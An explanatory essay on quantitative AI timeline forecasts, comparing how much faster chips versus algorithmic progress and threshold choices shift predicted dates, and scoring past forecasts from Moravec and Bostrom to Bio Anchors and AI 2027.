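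The rate for the whole industry depends heavily on where the measurement ends. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Fable 5's release, the highest public score rose at about 18 points a year. But no model on the list had beaten Fable 5 by early August, and measuring to that date reduces the rate to 15, close to the trend since 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks that explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those.

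Evidence from researchers' productivity is weaker. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if each researcher's output did double, the company's progress might not, because experiments also need chips and time to run.

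METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the 80 per cent figure.

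## Timeline models and the record of earlier forecasts

Most quantitative AI timelines start from a simple division. The forecaster chooses a threshold, the effective compute at which AI would reach a stated level of capability, and compares it with the effective compute of today's leading models. If the threshold is G times as high and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait in years is

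t = log₁₀ G / log₁₀ g

The estimated time remaining is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed, divided by g, the number gained each year. Faster processor generations affect this estimate only by raising g, which also depends on spending and algorithms. The formula assumes that capability closely follows effective compute. DeepSeek's R1 outscored V3 with the same base model, which suggests that this assumption is only approximate.

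### How much time faster chips would save

Suppose that advanced AI needs three more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, that will take 2.55 years. Chips contribute a factor of 1.49 to that annual growth, because their price-performance doubles about every 21 months.

Halving that doubling time would raise g from 15 to about 22 and shorten the wait by four months, to 2.22 years, but chips would still improve at a constant rate. Suppose instead that the doubling time shrinks, with the first doubling taking 21 months and each later one taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. This would save only about five days compared with a constant 21-month doubling time, because AI would reach the threshold before the second doubling was complete.

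| Price-performance of chips | Wait if spending keeps growing (years) | Wait if spending stops growing (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No further improvement | 2.99 | 6.29 |
| Doubles every 21 months | 2.55 | 4.61 |
| Each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last | 2.54 | 4.49 |
| Doubles every 10.4 months | 2.22 | 3.64 |

The last column is worth taking seriously because the industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If training budgets stay flat while algorithms still triple in efficiency each year, halving the chips' doubling time saves almost a year, and shortening it by 10 per cent saves about six weeks.

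Chips matter more if algorithms improve only when training runs grow, the scale-dependent extreme described earlier. With flat budgets, the wait would then be about ten years, and halving the chips' doubling time would cut it to five. Accelerating chip generations also matter more when the threshold is far away, because more generations fit into the wait. With twelve orders of magnitude to go and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, making each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last saves about half a year if spending keeps growing and four years if it doesn't.

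An error in the threshold can easily matter more than all this. At 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold error moves the date by ten months, more than twice as far as halving the chips' doubling time does.

### Thresholds from brains

In a 2020 draft report usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, tried to estimate from biology how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The term means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Several of her estimates assume a model that does about as much computing as a human brain, but they differ in whether the model has to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Her highest estimate counts the computation done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes how she combined six such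 anchors into one probability distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training run. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years from 2025, so a dollar would buy 32 per cent more each year. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of a leading economy's GDP, and that algorithms would become roughly 30 per cent more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, with a median of about 2050.

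Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) sets the threshold in the same way but lets AI speed up its own development before reaching it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. AI takes over more of these tasks as effective compute grows, which speeds up research. A central parameter is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

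In Davidson's model, AI helps design better chips, which is the feedback that the premise depends on. But this feedback becomes strong late. John Crox re-ran the model in 2025 with newer data, and in his central scenario hardware efficiency rises by about four orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. As in the speed explosion, most of the acceleration in chips comes too late to make advanced AI arrive sooner.

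### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Its threshold for automated coding comes from extrapolating METR's time horizon. Its hardware assumptions, given in the supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), are surprisingly ordinary.

Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Chip production would contribute a factor of 1.65 a year and better chips a factor of 1.35. The leading company's computing would grow 3.4-fold a year because its share of the total would also grow. On a logarithmic scale, better chips would account for about a quarter of the leading company's growth.

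Dean got the 1.35 figure from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold improvement per unit of silicon over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

The scenario also has AI designing chips in 2027. Dean thought this would raise the average chip's efficiency that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, a gain of 9 per cent. He believed that chip improvements keep getting harder and that companies would use most of their automated researchers for other work. Shorter chip generations therefore account for almost none of the speed in one of the best-known scenarios of very fast AI progress.

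Dean's forecast has held up well so far. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for 2025, and Epoch AI counted at least 15 million early in 2026. Quarterly sales of computing power have also grown slightly faster than he projected the total stock would grow.

Dean expected that after 2027 a shortage of silicon wafers would slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on his work, projects that growth in total AI computing will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031 because of supply bottlenecks, mainly in the machines that print the finest circuits. If that is right, anyone who expects AI in the 2030s should plan for computing growth to slow rather than accelerate.

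### Thresholds from current AI systems

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since replaced its original timeline model. The new model forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

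The first version of the model set the threshold by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. AI Futures Project added two alternatives in its August 2026 update. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

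In the simplest version of his uplift method, Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes the engineers twice as fast, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and with that starting value the same calculation gives about 45 months. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. However, this agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people guessed the parameters for each method.

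None of the three methods includes AI speeding up hardware research. The forecasters adjust for this by hand when estimating how fast AI improves after the Automated Coder arrives. In most of the model's simulations, software provides more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

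Modelling choices have changed these forecasts much more than faster chips plausibly could. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, mainly because the group assumed less help from AI before full automation. By August 2026 the group judged that actual progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year before Kokotajlo's median in the first-quarter update.

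### If growth in compute slows

A slowdown in compute would delay AI much more if algorithms slowed down with it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they would. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the computation that researchers spend on experiments, λ is how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

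The equation leaves out researchers, human or artificial, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and his co-authors state. When they added human researchers, using rough estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

They checked one prediction of the model with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only compute differs, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91 per cent of the variation within them, and 95 per cent after a correction for inefficient ratios of training text to model size. The line flattened slightly at the top. Most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores instead of measured on METR's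 tasks.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then slows. The 50 per cent time horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80 per cent reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies, because the 80 per cent horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen in the slow years. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer. For example, a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

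Faster chips help more in this model than in the simple formula because cheaper computation also speeds up algorithmic progress. For example, if the time horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows at the same rate, halving the doubling time of price-performance would shorten the horizon's doubling time to a little over five months. That would partly offset a slowdown in spending. The forecast assumes that chips keep improving at their average rate since 2018.

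The main reason to doubt these delays is that growth in the time horizon has sped up since 2024 without a clear matching increase in training compute, perhaps because of reasoning training. The model needs a constant ratio between growth in the horizon and growth in compute, which the data up to 2025 seemed to show. METR's own researchers predicted a more modest slowdown in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected limits on compute to slow the time horizon's growth somewhat, and extra investment in algorithms to partly compensate.

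### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have forecast AI from hardware trends for almost 40 years. Their predictions about computers and about AI have often differed greatly in accuracy, so it helps to score them separately.

The roboticist Hans Moravec published one of the earliest such forecasts in 1988. He estimated from the workings of the human retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Extrapolating from the historical growth in computing, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at roughly the same time. In 1999 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040. Supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations per second by 2008, but human-level AI was still far off.

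The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the assumption that the intervals were shrinking. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) noted that recent doubling times for processors were as short as twelve months, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. Twelve months was a reasonable estimate for the 1990s, but progress then slowed, and a forecast that the doubling time would keep falling would have been badly wrong.

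Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes this as a surprisingly good record compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. The date looks much less eccentric now than it did then. But the accelerating hardware trend behind Kurzweil's forecast did not continue in general-purpose processors, and AI developers relied on bigger budgets and specialised chips instead. If his date proves right, the hardware trend he expected will be only part of the reason.

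Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2030 to 15 per cent and gave 60 per cent by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported that Cotra's median had moved ten years earlier. Cotra's main reasons did not include faster processor generations; they were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training AI on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress in the field.

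| Forecaster | Hardware forecast | Result | AI forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010 | Correct | Human-level AI by about 2010 | Wrong |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Doubling times as short as 12 months | Slowed after 2000 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | Accelerating growth | Wrong for general-purpose processors after 2005 | AGI in the late 2020s | Open |
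| Cotra, 2020 | Price halves every 2.5 years | Close, slightly slow | Median about 2050, later 2040 | Open |

### The error in Bio Anchors

Cotra's forecast is the most useful one to examine in detail because she published a number for every step. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that she was nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Her big mistake was underestimating progress in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while she had forecast an annual improvement of 30 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition software, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that progress towards transformative AI might be harder than progress on one narrow test.

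The threshold formula shows roughly how much each error mattered. Alexander puts the gap in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table starts in 2020 and, unlike her full model, holds growth constant, so its dates are only illustrative.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Date after twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates from 2025 | 2.4× | 2051 |
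| Chips improve 49 per cent a year instead of 32 | 2.7× | 2047 |
| Algorithms triple in efficiency each year | 5.6× | 2036 |
| Actual growth, according to Astral Codex Ten | 10.7× | 2032 |

Correcting chips alone moves the date by four years, while correcting algorithms alone moves it by fifteen. (Alexander gives the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected as 3.6-fold a year, but he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute, so it may be a slip. A rate of 2.4-fold fits Cotra's published median better.)

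Alexander reports that updating Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data brings AGI forward to 2030. Crox, who made the update, found that the new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the threshold by almost four orders of magnitude. He lowered it because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, a judgement that is much harder to check than a growth rate.

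The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that Bio Anchors mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. The second criticism proved more important. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values rather than ranges for quantities such as the price halving time. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as many forecasters' medians are today.

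### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts have a more basic problem than a bad parameter. In 2021 he wrote an imaginary debate with Moravec in which he divides the timing of AGI into three factors. The first is how much computing power is available, which follows a steady line on a chart. The second is how much people know about building minds, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI needs at any given level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about this. Ignorance of any one factor is enough to ruin the forecast.

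Moravec's record fits the objection very well, since he was right about the computers and wrong about the AI. Estimates of the brain's computing power illustrate the third factor. Moravec's figure of 10 trillion operations per second is seven to eight orders of magnitude below a 2023 estimate by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. If hardware improved 15-fold a year, it would take six to seven years to close that gap. If it improved a hundredfold every 15 years, roughly the rate Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect, it would take more than 50 years.

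Cotra's defenders accept that the threshold is uncertain but think the method is still useful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that Bio Anchors was the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew, with some caveats. Alexander notes that Cotra's very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model that plans over hours or days barely changes her result, though he admits that this may have been luck.

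Alexander's stronger reply is about the second factor. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI that would make the old calculations irrelevant. So far, progress has mostly been measurable as growth in effective compute, and Alexander considers the speed-up of 2024 too small to be the break Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would probably arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded early or because people invented something better. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right about that.

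These replies are convincing about the growth rate but much less convincing about the threshold. Nobody has reached AGI, so nobody knows how much effective compute it takes, and the forecasts Cotra got right are little evidence about that amount. The AI Futures model switched from brains to coding uplift partly because of this problem. An extrapolation from what AI can already do doesn't have to project as far, and forecasters can check it every few months.

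### Slow hardware as a reason for long timelines

Grace (2017), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years but now seemed to need about twelve. She stressed that the data were messy; they came from theoretical GPU speeds and one set of benchmark records. The slowdown agrees with the later studies of general-purpose processors. Yet AI developers increased training compute more than fourfold a year throughout this period, and ChatGPT appeared five years after her report, which suggests that slower hardware progress is weak evidence for late AI.

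*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes a more ambitious argument for long timelines. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is deployed at scale, a much higher bar than an AI that writes software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results to get 0.4 per cent.

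They gave a 16 per cent chance to the hardest condition, running an AI worker for less than $25 an hour. They estimated that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain in both cost and energy. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, because semiconductor physics limits energy efficiency and transistors have no real successor. They put an 80 per cent chance on AI needing an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction.

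Two orders of magnitude in 15 years is growth of 36 per cent a year, and Dean assumed 35 per cent for chip efficiency in *AI 2027*. The figures measure slightly different things, but the forecasters expect nearly the same progress in chips. They disagree about the threshold, the definition of success, and the conditions other than chip progress that must be met. Even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had treated affordable AI workers as certain, their estimate would have risen only to 2.5 per cent.

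As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge, multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small answer. The method is fair only if each probability fully accounts for what the world would be like once all the earlier conditions had been met. Companies would then have AI that learns quickly and works cheaply, and so a strong reason to build factories and power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, but they put the chance of producing enough chips and electricity at only 46 per cent.

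Hardware has since improved a little faster than they expected, at least in performance per dollar. If that measure keeps growing 49 per cent a year for AI chips, it will rise about 400-fold in 15 years, rather than the 100-fold implied by their rate of 36 per cent. However, the uncertainty interval for the 49 per cent estimate extends down to 36 per cent.

The evidence on transistors gives more support to their pessimism. TSMC's 3-nanometre node, which arrived in 2023, made the densest chips only about 35 per cent denser. The next nodes from TSMC and Intel should pack memory cells less than 20 per cent more tightly. The industry's road map has postponed a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance from one line to the next) from 2028 to 2033. Companies have so far made up for the slower gains by buying more chips.
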